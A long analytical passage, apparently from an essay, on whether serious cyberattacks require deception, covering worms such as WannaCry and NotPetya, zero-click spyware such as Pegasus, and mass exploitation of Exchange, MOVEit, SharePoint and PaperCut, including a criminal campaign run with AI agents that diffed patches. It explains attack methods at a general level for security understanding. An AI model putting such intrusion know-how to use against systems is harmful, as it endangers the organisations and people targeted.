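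Hutchins doubted that the attackers had meant the domain as a kill switch, though people usually call it that. Some systems for studying malware answer every request for a domain, even an unregistered one. He thought the attackers had added the check so that the worm would shut down in such a system before anyone could examine it. He also warned that they could remove the check and try again.

WannaCry affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England for the NHS, the public health service, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public-spending watchdog, the National Audit Office. The worm locked 34 of the trusts out of devices. The other 46 reported disruption but were not classed as infected, and many of them had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. The worm also infected 595 general practices. The NHS cancelled an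 estimated 19,494 appointments, which officials extrapolated from 6,912 known cancellations, and five hospitals had to divert some emergency patients. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient, but at least 139 patients had urgent referrals for possible cancer cancelled.

Every infected NHS organisation was running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows. Most of the infected devices used Windows 7, for which the March fix was available, and the NHS's technology agency had sent alerts about it on 17 March and 28 April. The National Audit Office notes that better control of internet-facing firewalls would have protected even the unpatched machines. This was widespread carelessness, but nobody had tricked the staff into leaving the fix uninstalled.

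WannaCry earned very little. Its standard demand was $300 in bitcoin per computer. The attackers' accounts held about $142,000 from 338 payments when they were emptied on 3 August, according to The Register's *WannaCrypt victims paid out over $140k in Bitcoin to get files unscrambled* (2017). That is roughly one payment for every 600 infected computers. One likely reason is that paying seldom helped. According to the affidavit, WannaCry had no automatic way to match a payment to a victim's key, so the few victims who recovered their files had to contact the attackers with proof that they had paid. The attackers still needed victims to choose to pay, even though the exploit had infected the computers without anyone's cooperation.

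### Did WannaCry begin with a phishing email?

Early reports often blamed email. On the day of the attack, Rapid7's *Wanna Decryptor WNCRY Ransomware Explained* (2017) described phishing as one of two likely ways WannaCry was spreading. Recorded Future's *WannaCry Ransomware Analysis* cited an FBI alert that named phishing or compromised remote-desktop access as the initial means of entry. Microsoft had found no evidence of how the first infections happened, but it listed emails that tricked users into running the worm as one of two "highly possible" explanations.

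This was a reasonable guess, since most ransomware did arrive by email. Criminals also happened to be sending different ransomware, called Jaff, in bulk emails at about the same time, which made the guess easy to believe. BAE Systems' *WanaCrypt0r Ransomworm* (2017) notes that other researchers had dismissed the reports of phishing as relating only to Jaff.

Adam McNeil of the security company Malwarebytes had suspected email too. He and his colleagues spent the weekend searching the company's records of malicious messages for the one that had started the outbreak, but found nothing. McNeil concludes in *How did the WannaCry ransomworm spread?* that the attackers looked for machines whose file-sharing service was open to the internet and attacked them directly. He acknowledges that this is an inference, because he had no definitive records from victims, but the explanation fit reports that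 staff had arrived at work to find their machines already infected.

Other investigators independently reached the same conclusion. Sophos' *WannaCry the ransomware worm that didn’t arrive on a phishing hook* (2017) reports finding no trace of an email program at the start of the infections, only a compromised Windows file-sharing component. The technology agency of England's National Health Service (NHS) confirmed that WannaCry had spread over the internet and the NHS's own network, and found no case of it spreading through the NHS email system.

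The evidence against a mass phishing campaign is strong, because a large one would have left copies in the email records that these companies searched. A single email to one person could have escaped notice, and neither the affidavit nor any other public source establishes which computer WannaCry infected first. But an attacker can start a worm from a computer he already controls, so WannaCry could have started without anyone being tricked.

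### NotPetya

NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017, about six weeks after WannaCry, and is harder to classify. It first reached its victims through M.E.Doc, an accounting program popular in Ukraine. *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017), by the security company ESET, describes how the attackers had hidden a backdoor, a concealed way to control a machine, inside one of the program's legitimate components. ESET thought they could hardly have done this without access to M.E.Doc's source code. SC Magazine lists three releases that contained the backdoor, dated 14 April, 15 May and 22 June.

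On the morning of the attack, the attackers used an administrator's stolen login to take control of M.E.Doc's update server. Within about 15 minutes, they had reconfigured it to pass traffic to their own server. SecurityWeek's *NotPetya Operators Accessed M.E.Doc Server Using Stolen Credentials* reports Cisco's finding that all installations of the malware came through the M.E.Doc update system.

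Once inside an organisation, NotPetya spread by itself. It used EternalBlue against machines that lacked the March fix, and it collected passwords from infected machines and used them, with ordinary Windows administration tools, to log in to others. Even a fully patched computer could therefore be infected if its administrator's password was on an infected machine nearby. According to ESET, NotPetya used EternalBlue only inside networks and didn't attack random internet addresses as WannaCry had. It reached other countries through private network connections between M.E.Doc's users and their foreign business partners.

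Ukraine's cyber police confirmed that NotPetya had affected more than 2,000 companies in that country alone, according to Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection*. The most widely quoted estimate of the worldwide damage, more than $10 billion, is best read as a rough total. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to the president, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg for a 2018 article in *Wired*. The Danish shipping company Maersk estimated its own losses at $200 million to $300 million.

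NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but its makers don't seem to have wanted the money, because they hadn't designed the encryption to be reversible. SecurityWeek describes it as a data-destroying tool disguised as ransomware, and reports that researchers linked it to a group known as TeleBots or Sandworm, which had attacked Ukraine before. The ransom demand was a lie, but it appeared after the malware was running, so it played no part in getting in. If the aim was to hurt Ukrainian businesses, the attack succeeded, but an attacker who wants to keep controlling a computer can't do so after wrecking it.

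The public evidence shows that the NotPetya attackers had an administrator's stolen login for M.E.Doc's update server, but not how they stole it. They could have phished an employee, exploited a flaw, or found a password that someone had used elsewhere. CNCF's *NotPetya*, an entry in a catalogue of supply-chain attacks, says that they probably also got into the system where M.E.Doc's programmers stored their code. That would suggest a deep intrusion, but it doesn't show how the attackers first got in. When ESET published its analysis, it didn't know how long the attackers had been using the backdoor or what else they had sent through it.

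Accounts of how customers received the malicious updates differ slightly, which leaves some doubt about whether anyone was deceived. ESET says the updates were "applied automatically without user interaction", which would mean that no user had to approve them. The Hill's *NotPetya installed on Ukrainian computers came with an email harvesting backdoor* says that the first victims "inadvertently installed" the malware as part of software updates. This might mean that some of them approved an update, or it might be a loose description of an automatic process. ESET's account is probably more reliable because its wording is more specific and the company analyzed the backdoor itself.

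The automatic process existed because customers trusted M.E.Doc, but they trusted it for ordinary business reasons, and there is no evidence that the attackers told them anything to win that trust. Any customers who approved the update by hand remain a disputed case, like the administrator in the earlier example.

### A recent worm: Shai-Hulud

Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in September 2025, spread through npm, an online registry where programmers share packages of reusable JavaScript code. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched their computer for login tokens. If it found one for npm, it used the token to publish infected versions of the programmer's own packages. Anyone who then installed those packages could pass the worm on. It infected hundreds of packages this way.

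Analysts disagreed about how the worm started. Some suspected phishing emails that appeared to come from npm and asked programmers to update their login settings. Others traced it to tokens stolen a few weeks earlier in an attack on Nx, a popular programming tool. That attack had exploited a flaw in Nx's automated publishing process, so if they were right, the chain of attacks may have begun without deceiving anyone.

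The later infections raise the same problem as NotPetya's update, because automated systems at many companies fetch packages with nobody watching, while some programmers install them by hand.

### The verdicts

Slammer is the clearest counterexample to the claim that every serious cyberattack starts with deception, and it is enough on its own to refute that claim. The flaw it exploited was public, the worm spread without any action by people at the victim organizations, and its author could have launched it from any computer with an internet connection. It also meets the standard for seriousness, because it interrupted banking and an emergency call service.

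The Morris worm also broke in by purely technical means. But it mainly disrupted research computers, so someone defending the claim that every serious cyberattack begins with deception could fairly set it aside as not serious enough.

WannaCry did more harm to essential services than Slammer, and there is good evidence that it entered English hospitals without deceiving anyone. But nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got EternalBlue, the exploit it used. If they tricked someone at the NSA, the attack used an exploit obtained by deception, and the strictest reading of the test would count that against it. That reading seems too strict, because anyone could download the exploit by May. WannaCry's entry was purely technical on any ordinary reading, though Slammer is the safer example.

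Slammer and WannaCry hit whatever happened to be vulnerable, so they don't show that an attacker can break into a particular target without deception. Worms can be aimed, as Stuxnet was at Iran's nuclear programme, but most of the evidence on chosen targets comes from other kinds of attack.

NotPetya needed no deception to spread inside networks, and probably none to reach most M.E.Doc customers. Its entry as a whole remains unclassified because nobody can rule out that the attackers phished a M.E.Doc employee. Shai-Hulud is unclassified for the same reason, but it is a weaker candidate for an attack without deception because phishing was one of the leading explanations for how it started.

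## Pegasus and other phone exploits that need no tap

Slammer and WannaCry infected whatever vulnerable machines they found. Governments that buy spyware instead choose a person and try to get into that person's phone. The best-known company selling to them is NSO Group, an Israeli firm founded in 2010. Its spyware, Pegasus, lets an operator read a phone's messages and turn on its microphone and camera. NSO's customers have used Pegasus both with and without deception, so we can compare the two methods.

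### How an attacker reaches a phone whose owner does nothing

A phone accepts messages and calls from strangers, and it has to process them before its owner sees anything. It must identify the file type of a picture, unpack the file and draw it before the picture can appear in a chat, and it must read the call setup data from the caller's phone before it can ring. A flaw in the code that reads this incoming data, which programmers call parsing code, gives an attacker the same opening as a flaw in a mail server.

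Phones contain a lot of parsing code, some of it for formats that hardly anyone still uses. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, studied how Apple's iMessage handled looping GIFs. iMessage processed these files after a message arrived but well before displaying it. If a file labelled as a GIF was really in another format, the phone detected that format and parsed the file accordingly. A stranger who knew only the target's phone number or Apple account name could therefore send data to the code for more than 20 image formats.

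Attackers usually need several exploits in a row, called a chain, because phone makers run risky code in a sandbox, a restricted environment cut off from the rest of the phone. The first exploit takes over the program that parses the message. Another escapes the sandbox, often by attacking the kernel, the core of the operating system. The attacker can then install the spyware, which collects data and sends it back. In a one-click attack, unlike a zero-click one, the owner sets off the chain by opening a link.

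### The text messages that Ahmed Mansoor distrusted

On 10 and 11 August 2016, Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights defender in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages promising "new secrets" about people tortured in the country's prisons. Each contained a link. Mansoor was suspicious because attackers had targeted him with spyware from two other companies in 2011 and 2012. He sent the messages to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that investigates digital surveillance.

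Citizen Lab's *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016) reports that its researchers opened the link on their own iPhone and watched unknown software install itself. The exploit chain used three zero-days, and the software appeared to be Pegasus. The attack still relied on deception, because the chain could not start until Mansoor believed the story and tapped the link.

Mansoor's caution also meant that the attackers lost their exploits. About two weeks after the first message, Apple fixed all three flaws for every iPhone that installed the update. A broker called Zerodium had paid $1 million for a similar chain the previous November. The case supports the earlier argument that a failed lie gives the target something to report.

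NSO seems to have had a way to avoid lures even before this. Citizen Lab found what appeared to be NSO product documents from 2013 among emails leaked from a rival company. The documents described a one-click method and a zero-click method, which used a special kind of text message to make the phone open a link automatically. But many newer phones ignored or restricted such messages, and mobile networks could block them. The lure sent to Mansoor may therefore have been a fallback because the zero-click method no longer worked on his phone.

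### Attacks through WhatsApp and iMessage

In the spring of 2019, attackers tried to infect the phones of about 1,400 WhatsApp users with Pegasus by exploiting a flaw in the app's voice-call code. They called each phone, and the call could infect it even if nobody answered. Only some of the phones were infected. WhatsApp fixed the flaw that May and sued NSO in October. Documents from the lawsuit later showed that NSO had developed another way to infect phones through WhatsApp and kept using it after the suit began.

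Other attacks went through iMessage. Security Affairs' *New zero-click exploit used to target Bahraini activists’ iPhones with NSO spyware* reports that Citizen Lab found attackers had hacked the iPhones of nine Bahraini activists with Pegasus between June 2020 and February 2021. Some of the hacks used zero-click exploits that Citizen Lab named KISMET or FORCEDENTRY.

Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2021), in *FORCEDENTRY*, describe finding the second exploit on a Saudi activist's phone. Attackers had used it since at least February 2021, and Apple fixed the flaw on 13 September, so it worked for about seven months or longer. It got past BlastDoor, a sandbox Apple had recently built to make iMessage safer (SecurityWeek, 2021). Beer and Groß explain that the vulnerable step ran outside BlastDoor, so the attackers avoided the sandbox rather than breaking through it. Apple later moved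 GIF processing inside the sandbox.

FORCEDENTRY also shows why it is harder to attack a phone without a tap. An attacker who gets someone to open a web page can usually run a small program in the browser, which can inspect the phone's memory and adjust the attack. An image file can't normally run such a program, so NSO used more than 70,000 image-drawing commands to build the equivalent of a small computer inside the phone, according to Beer and Groß. They called FORCEDENTRY "one of the most technically sophisticated exploits we've ever seen".

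In September 2023, Citizen Lab found another zero-click exploit on the phone of an employee of a Washington civil society organisation. Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* (2023) announced the discovery about a week later, on the day Apple released a fix. *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, 2025) lists two flaws that Apple fixed that day, one in its image-handling software and one in its Wallet app. The exploit worked on iPhones running Apple's latest software, so even an owner who installed every update and distrusted every stranger would have been vulnerable.

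FORCEDENTRY and BLASTPASS both count as purely technical entry. FORCEDENTRY used a mislabelled file, but the label misled only software. Neither attack interrupted services that many people depend on, so Slammer remains the better counterexample to the claim about serious attacks. Unlike the worms, though, the phone exploits show that attackers can pick their victims in advance and still get in without deceiving them.

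### What the attackers gained, and what it cost them

A target's judgement offers no protection against an exploit that needs no lure. Mansoor escaped in 2016 because he recognised a suspicious message, but FORCEDENTRY did not require its target to tap a link.

Secrecy probably mattered at least as much to NSO's customers. According to the 2013 documents, keeping the target unsuspecting was more important than keeping the spyware running, and the spyware could delete itself if discovery seemed likely. Zero-click attacks suit this aim, though they can still leave traces. Researchers found FORCEDENTRY and BLASTPASS by examining phones, which takes expertise that most victims don't have. *Exploit archaeology* (O'Cearbhaill and Marczak, 2022) notes that attackers had used zero-click exploits against human rights defenders for more than five years, with little public analysis of the exploits.

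In September 2019, the exploit broker Zerodium offered up to $2 million for a chain of exploits that took lasting control of an iPhone with no click, and up to $1 million for one that needed a single click. The difference suggests that not having to lure the target into clicking was worth about $1 million per chain. These were one buyer's maximum offers, so they are only a rough guide to what exploits sold for.

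### Other makers, and attacks found in 2025 and 2026

NSO isn't the only organisation with this ability. In June 2023, the Russian security company Kaspersky announced that it had found spyware on the iPhones of several dozen of its own employees, in a campaign it called Operation Triangulation. An iMessage with a malicious attachment started the infection without any action by the owner. The attack used four zero-days, one of which relied on an undocumented feature of Apple's chips. The oldest traces dated from 2019. Kaspersky noticed the spyware only through unusual traffic on its office Wi-Fi. Russia's security service blamed American intelligence, but Kaspersky did not name an attacker.

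The attack on Kaspersky employees' phones is the best evidence that a wary, well-informed person can be hacked without making a mistake. Kaspersky's staff study malware for a living, and the company had tools to monitor its own network, yet the attackers may have been inside some of the phones for years.

Paragon, another company founded in Israel, sells spyware called Graphite. In January 2025, WhatsApp warned about 90 people, including journalists and activists, that attackers had targeted them with it. Citizen Lab reported that the attackers had added targets to a WhatsApp group and sent a PDF, which the targets' phones parsed automatically. In June, Citizen Lab confirmed that Graphite had also infected the iPhones of two journalists in Europe through a zero-click attack on iMessage.

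Such attacks have continued. Citizen Lab confirms in *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) that someone infected a Serbian student protester's iPhone through a zero-click iMessage exploit between December 2025 and January 2026. Citizen Lab believes Apple had fixed the flaw by iOS 18.4.1, released in April 2025. If so, the phone was probably missing months of updates. The infection still involved no deception, but it is weaker evidence than BLASTPASS of what attackers can do to someone who takes every precaution.

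The newest method infects devices through advertisements. Websites and apps sell advertising space in split-second auctions, and the bidders receive information about each device. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) describes how the Israeli company Discover-Tech used these auctions to profile millions of people and help spyware makers infect chosen targets. The target only had to load a page or an app that displayed the advertisement. Citizen Lab found that attackers had infected devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera this way with spyware from Candiru, another Israeli company. *How Targeted Ads Become a Pipeline for Zero-Click Mercenary Spyware* (Heer, 2026) quotes a CBC News report that at least 45 devices there were infected in 2024 and 2025.

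Intellexa, a competing spyware maker, may have the same ability. Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified* reports on leaked company documents describing a system that infects a device when its owner merely views an advertisement. The documents are evidence of what Intellexa offered, whereas Citizen Lab has technical evidence of actual Pegasus infections at Al Jazeera.

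Smalley (2026), in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say*, writes that spyware operators who use the advertising method don't need social engineering. The victims were not deceived, since they were using websites and apps as they normally would, but the companies that carried the advertisements may have been. Discover-Tech presented itself as an ordinary advertising business and avoided giving those companies malicious code they might notice. If someone there approved it as a customer because of that false story, the entry depended on deception. The Al Jazeera infections are therefore less clear examples of purely technical entry than BLASTPASS or Operation Triangulation.

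### WhatsApp's lawsuit, and the continued use of lures

WhatsApp's case against NSO has produced both a ruling on the zero-click attacks of 2019 and new allegations about phishing. The court ruled in WhatsApp's favour in late 2024, and a jury awarded damages in 2025, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). In October 2025, Judge Phyllis Hamilton permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. She also cut the punitive damages from $167.3 million to $4 million, as CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reports.

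NSO appealed. *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, quotes the company's warning that such an order could "put NSO's entire enterprise at risk". NSO had reason to exaggerate in court, but the warning suggests that it relied heavily on WhatsApp to get into phones. The court refused in December 2025 to suspend the order during the appeal, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, filed a brief in the case in May 2026.

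In June 2026, WhatsApp's owner, Meta, accused NSO of breaking the order. The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) reports that the alleged attacks used one-click phishing messages meant to trick users into opening malicious links. WhatsApp's investigator had found 23 new accounts that he connected to NSO's testing. On 16 October, Hamilton declined to hold NSO in contempt. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, explains that WhatsApp had withheld details of its detection methods to avoid helping spyware companies, and that Hamilton found the remaining evidence insufficient.

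Other cases provide firmer evidence of lures. When Citizen Lab investigated the use of Pegasus against Catalan politicians and activists in 2022, it found both zero-click exploits and fraudulent text messages. One message imitated a boarding pass for a flight the target had booked.

Pegasus gives some support to both sides of the argument. Its operators had access to some of the best exploits in the world and still sent fake boarding passes, which supports the view that attackers prefer to start with people. A lure costs less to make, and using one may let an operator save a zero-click exploit for someone who won't fall for a lure. But cost explains this preference, and operators with a working zero-click exploit could get in without persuading the target of anything.

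### Prices, numbers and defences

Phone exploits have become more expensive since Zerodium's 2019 list. In 2024, another broker, Crowdfense, offered between $5 million and $7 million for a zero-click chain against iPhones. According to testimony in the WhatsApp trial, NSO charged European governments a standard price of $7 million between 2018 and 2020 for the ability to spy on 15 devices at a time. That is about $470,000 per device, though a customer could drop one target and move on to another. Few criminals could afford this, and a phishing email costs almost nothing. AI that finds flaws easily could lower the price of zero-click attacks.

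The known numbers of victims are small. The 2019 attack on WhatsApp users had about 1,400 targets, WhatsApp's warning about Graphite went to about 90 people, and Kaspersky found several dozen infected phones. The true totals are certainly higher, because these counts include only detected cases. In the lawsuit, an NSO executive put the number of devices infected through WhatsApp at anywhere from hundreds to tens of thousands. Even the top of that range is far below the 200,000 computers WannaCry reached.

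It's unclear how much of this limit is technical, since a finished exploit chain takes little work to reuse. But each use makes it more likely that someone will find the exploit and that Apple or WhatsApp will fix it for everyone, so a spy who wants to listen for months has good reason to use it sparingly. An attacker trying to seize as many phones as possible in one day might not care about discovery. No publicly known attack has tested whether that would work.

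Attackers also need a way to reach the chosen phone, usually a number or an account name. A number is not very hard to get, since most people give theirs to many others. Attackers can also use advertising to target a phone without either one. Discover-Tech's customers could pick out a device from the information sent to ad bidders.

Fixes come quickly once an attack is discovered, as they did after Mansoor's messages and BLASTPASS, but they are less effective against a company that keeps finding new flaws. Apple closed the routes used by KISMET, FORCEDENTRY and BLASTPASS, and each time NSO's customers later had another way in.

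In 2021, Beer and Groß wrote that the only way to prevent a zero-click attack was not to use a device. The next year, Apple introduced a partial defense called Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk. It blocks most types of message attachment, turns off some complex web features and stops FaceTime calls from people the owner hasn't contacted. These restrictions reduce the amount of unsolicited data that the phone processes automatically. Citizen Lab believed that Lockdown Mode would have blocked BLASTPASS.

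Lockdown Mode is off by default and makes a phone less convenient to use. It also can't fix flaws in third-party apps such as WhatsApp. Someone in Mansoor's position today would have to turn it on before an attack, because a zero-click exploit gives no warning.

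## Break-ins through internet-facing services

A company's mail server holds every employee's messages, while a phone exploit gives a spy only one person's. Mail servers also accept connections from anywhere on the internet, so an attacker who finds a flaw in a popular server program can use it against thousands of organisations within days.

### Why attackers go straight for these machines

Mail servers, file-transfer tools, remote-access gateways and firewalls have to process traffic from unknown sources. A gateway, for example, has to respond to a login attempt before it can verify who is connecting. The code that handles that initial request runs before any password check, so a flaw in it can let in someone without a password.

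Many of these products also have broad privileges. GreyNoise's *AI Orchestrated Campaign Against PaperCut NG/MF* (2026) notes that PaperCut, a program for managing office printing, runs on Windows with the highest system privileges by default. It also usually connects to the directory that controls an organisation's user accounts. A file-transfer tool may have less power over the network, but it stores files that a thief would want.

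*M-Trends 2026*, a yearly review by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that routers and remote-access gateways typically lack the monitoring software found on ordinary computers (Kutscher, 2026). They have little storage and can't run it. Intruders using one type of malware stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days, while many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. By the time these organisations discover a break-in, they may be unable to learn how it began.

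### Finding every vulnerable machine

An attacker with a new exploit needs to find out who runs the flawed program. IPv4, the older and still most common internet address system, has about 3.7 billion publicly usable addresses. In 2013, researchers at the University of Michigan released ZMap, a program that can send about 1.4 million probes per second from one machine with a fast connection. At that rate, checking every one of those addresses for one kind of service takes about 44 minutes.

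Most attackers don't need to scan the internet themselves, because commercial search services do it continually and let customers look up machines by the software they run. GreyNoise found that the PaperCut attackers had drawn up target lists with one such service, Netlas. Unit 42 describes another attacker whose AI agent found targets through a similar service, FOFA.

An attacker can then use one exploit against every machine on the list. The attacker can also leave out whole countries or stop the attack, whereas someone who releases a worm loses control over where it goes.

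### Microsoft Exchange, 2021

Exchange is Microsoft's email server, which many organisations run on their own machines. DomainTools' *Examining Exchange Exploitation and its Lessons for Defenders* traces attacks on it to 3 January 2021. Three days later, Microsoft acknowledged the main flaw, known as ProxyLogon, to researchers who had found it independently. Microsoft released a fix on 2 March.

Microsoft (2021) describes four zero-days in Exchange. The first let an outsider send requests that Exchange treated as coming from the server itself, and the others let the attacker write files or run code. The attackers then installed web shells, small programs that accept commands over the web. CRN's *Microsoft Exchange Server Attacked By Chinese Hackers* reports that the security firm Volexity found an attacker could steal a mailbox knowing only which server to contact and whose mail to take.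 Two of the flaws worked only after a login, but an attacker could use the first flaw instead of an administrator's stolen password, so no employee had to be deceived.

Microsoft attributed the first attacks to Hafnium, a group it believes the Chinese state sponsors, and called them "limited and targeted". By 5 March, several other groups were using the same flaws. ITPro's *UK blames China for Microsoft Exchange Server attack* puts the number of other groups at ten or more. Microsoft's *Multiple Security Updates Released for Exchange Server* (2021) warned that attackers had probably planted some of the footholds for later use. In *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2021), Schneier predicted on 10 March that ransomware gangs would exploit the flaws within days. Three days later he added a note that they had.

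The FBI says the Hafnium campaign compromised more than 12,700 American organisations. The British government says it affected over a quarter of a million servers worldwide (Counter Terror Business, *UK holds China responsible for ‘pervasive pattern of hacking’*), though "affected" may include vulnerable servers that nobody broke into.

Hafnium's aim was espionage. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, contractors working for Chinese intelligence took email from an international law firm and searched it for terms such as "Chinese sources". Hundreds of web shells remained at the end of March 2021, and in April the department got a court's permission to remove them remotely. Italy extradited one of the two accused men, Xu Zewei, in April 2026. He has pleaded not guilty and says the police arrested the wrong man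 (Cluley, 2026, *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*).

### MOVEit, 2023

MOVEit Transfer is a program that companies use to send each other large or sensitive files. On 27 May 2023, at the start of a holiday weekend in the United States, a criminal gang called Cl0p began using a zero-day in the program's web page. The flaw was of a very old type, in which a program runs text from a visitor as instructions to its database. Cl0p used it to install a web shell and download whatever files the server held. The maker, Progress Software, released a fix on 31 May, but by then the gang had already stolen files from many of its victims.

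The security company Emsisoft eventually counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and about 96 million people whose data the gang had taken. Many of these organisations had never used MOVEit themselves. The BBC and British Airways, for example, lost employees' details because their payroll company, Zellis, used it.

Cl0p extorted money by threatening to publish the files of any organisation that refused to pay. It didn't encrypt anything. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with such gangs, estimated in July 2023 that Cl0p would make $75 million to $100 million, mostly from a few victims who paid very large sums. The gang published much of the other victims' data. The American government offered up to $10 million for information linking Cl0p to a foreign state, but in late 2024 the gang exploited file-transfer products from another company, Cleo.

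No employee at a victim organisation had to open or approve anything. The gang used threats to pressure people, but only after the theft. MOVEit is a weaker counterexample than Slammer in one respect, because the gang copied data without interrupting essential services. But it was still a serious attack, judged by the number of people harmed.

### Microsoft SharePoint, 2025

SharePoint stores and shares an organisation's internal documents. In May 2025, a Vietnamese researcher won $100,000 at a hacking contest in Berlin by breaking into a SharePoint server with two previously unknown flaws. Microsoft released fixes on 8 July, but attackers found ways around them. On 18 July, the Dutch security company Eye Security noticed break-ins at many organisations, in an attack that became known as ToolShell. Microsoft issued better fixes over the next few days.

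The attackers sent a request that got past SharePoint's login check and made the server run their code. They then copied the secret keys that SharePoint used to verify its own data. An intruder with these keys could forge data that the server would accept even after its owner had installed the fix, so owners also had to replace the keys.

Eye Security found about 400 compromised servers. One victim was the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, though the Energy Department said the attack had affected very few systems. Microsoft attributed the attacks to three groups based in China. Two were known for espionage, and the third used its access to install ransomware. The new fixes and keys closed this route, but victims still had to find anything else the intruders had left behind.

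The break-ins didn't depend on deceiving anyone at the victim organisations. How the attackers learned of the flaws is less certain. Microsoft saw attempts to use them from 7 July, the day before the first fixes, and news reports said it was investigating a possible leak from a programme that gives security companies early warning of flaws. There is no public evidence that anyone obtained the details by a trick. If someone did, that would count as deception under the strictest reading of the test, and the same would apply to WannaCry's stolen exploit.

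### PaperCut, 2026

The attacks on PaperCut in August 2026 show how much AI can shorten the time between a secret flaw and mass exploitation. Huntress' *PaperCut Actively Exploited* (2026) records a break-in of less than two minutes at a Huntress customer on 26 August, before any public warning.

On the morning of 27 August, Australian time, a customer in education reported a compromised server to PaperCut, which is based in Australia. PaperCut's *Behind the scenes* (2026), written by the company's chief executive, says that staff first suspected an old flaw that the customer hadn't fixed. The server's logs suggested a new one. PaperCut told customers to take their servers off the public internet and released an emergency fix about sixteen and a half hours after the report.

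Two flaws made the attack possible. The first was that the program could check whether a visitor was allowed to see one page while carrying out an action from a different page. This let an attacker change the server's settings, and the second flaw let the attacker use some of those settings to load their own code. PaperCut's *URGENT Security Advisory* (2026) rates both flaws as requiring no action by a user.

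Defenders built their own exploits to understand the danger. Huntress reproduced the whole attack. According to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026), Google found that Huntress and other researchers had used large language models to make working exploits within a day of disclosure. A criminal could presumably have done the same.

GreyNoise followed a probably Russian-speaking attacker who, on 31 August, used AI agents running on a Chinese DeepSeek model to compare the fixed and unfixed versions of PaperCut and work out what had changed. The agents had code running on a real victim's server in just under four hours. When the full campaign started the next morning, they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the evening of 2 September, they had compromised at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48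 countries. Nearly half of the servers belonged to schools, universities and other educational bodies, probably because so many of them use PaperCut.

A person was still giving the orders. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes files the attacker left on an open server, including a note that the "user" had interrupted a long scan. Blackpoint found no new hacking technique in the files and thought AI had helped the attacker most by reducing the human work needed to write, debug and repeat the attacks.

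The campaign didn't need an employee's help at any stage. The attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 of the organisations it broke into, in part because the agents didn't follow up on every break-in and a commercial web filter stopped at least one attempt. GreyNoise couldn't tell whether the attacker planned to steal data, install ransomware or sell the access to someone else. By 10 September, PaperCut was receiving far fewer reports of new break-ins, though attackers were still targeting exposed, unpatched servers.

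### Salt Typhoon and the telephone companies

Spies have also used this route against some very valuable targets. In late 2024, American officials disclosed that a Chinese state-backed group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine American telecoms companies, including AT&T and Verizon. The group had taken the call records of more than a million people, many of them around Washington, and had listened to some calls by people in politics and government. It had also reached the companies' systems for court-ordered wiretaps, which could reveal to a foreign government which of its agents the FBI was watching.

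Investigators agree that the group worked through routers and other network equipment, but they know less about how it first got in. Cisco's researchers examined several of the break-ins and found only one in which the intruders had probably exploited a flaw in a Cisco device. The company had fixed that flaw in 2018. In the other break-ins, the intruders had used valid logins. Cisco couldn't establish how they had obtained all of them, and some may have come from phishing.

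The evidence of exploits is firmer for other victims. Canada's cyber agency reported that intruders, probably from Salt Typhoon, had exploited a Cisco flaw in February 2025 to take over three devices at a Canadian telecoms company. Cisco had fixed the flaw 16 months earlier. In August 2025, American and allied agencies wrote that the group was having considerable success exploiting publicly known flaws in network equipment, and that they had not seen it use zero-days.

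Salt Typhoon as a whole can't be classified, because its best-known American break-ins may have started with stolen logins. The Canadian break-in is a clearer case of purely technical entry into a telecoms company. AT&T and Verizon said at the end of 2024 that they had secured their networks, but the group went on attacking others. By August 2025, the FBI had counted victims in 80 countries.

### When a fix existed, and when it didn't

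Some of these victims had carelessly left an available fix uninstalled, but not every break-in came down to human carelessness. An administrator who installed every update on the day it came out would still have been exposed. The attackers on Exchange had 58 days between the first attacks that Volexity dated and Microsoft's fix. Cl0p had four days with MOVEit, which was enough to steal from many of its victims, and PaperCut's first attackers had a day or two. With SharePoint, even customers who had promptly installed the first fix were vulnerable to the attacks of 18 July.

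The objection has more force against the n-day attacks, which include the ransomware that followed the Exchange fix, many of the later PaperCut break-ins, and the exploits investigators have linked to Salt Typhoon. Releasing a fix can even increase the danger for anyone who delays installing it, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw, as the PaperCut agents did. According to Riley, Google thinks attackers may find this a more efficient use of language models than searching for zero-days.

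Even here, the neglect was often partial or hard to avoid. Microsoft said that 92 percent of customers had patched Exchange by the end of March 2021, within a month of the fix. If that share applied to the quarter of a million servers in the British figure, about 20,000 would still have been vulnerable. PaperCut never released a fix for version 23 or earlier, which accounted for 47 percent of the roughly 2,500 installations that Huntress tracked. Owners of those installations had to upgrade or take the server off the public internet. PaperCut also skipped some of the usual testing for its emergency fixes, and an early one broke a common way of logging in, so administrators had good reason to hesitate.

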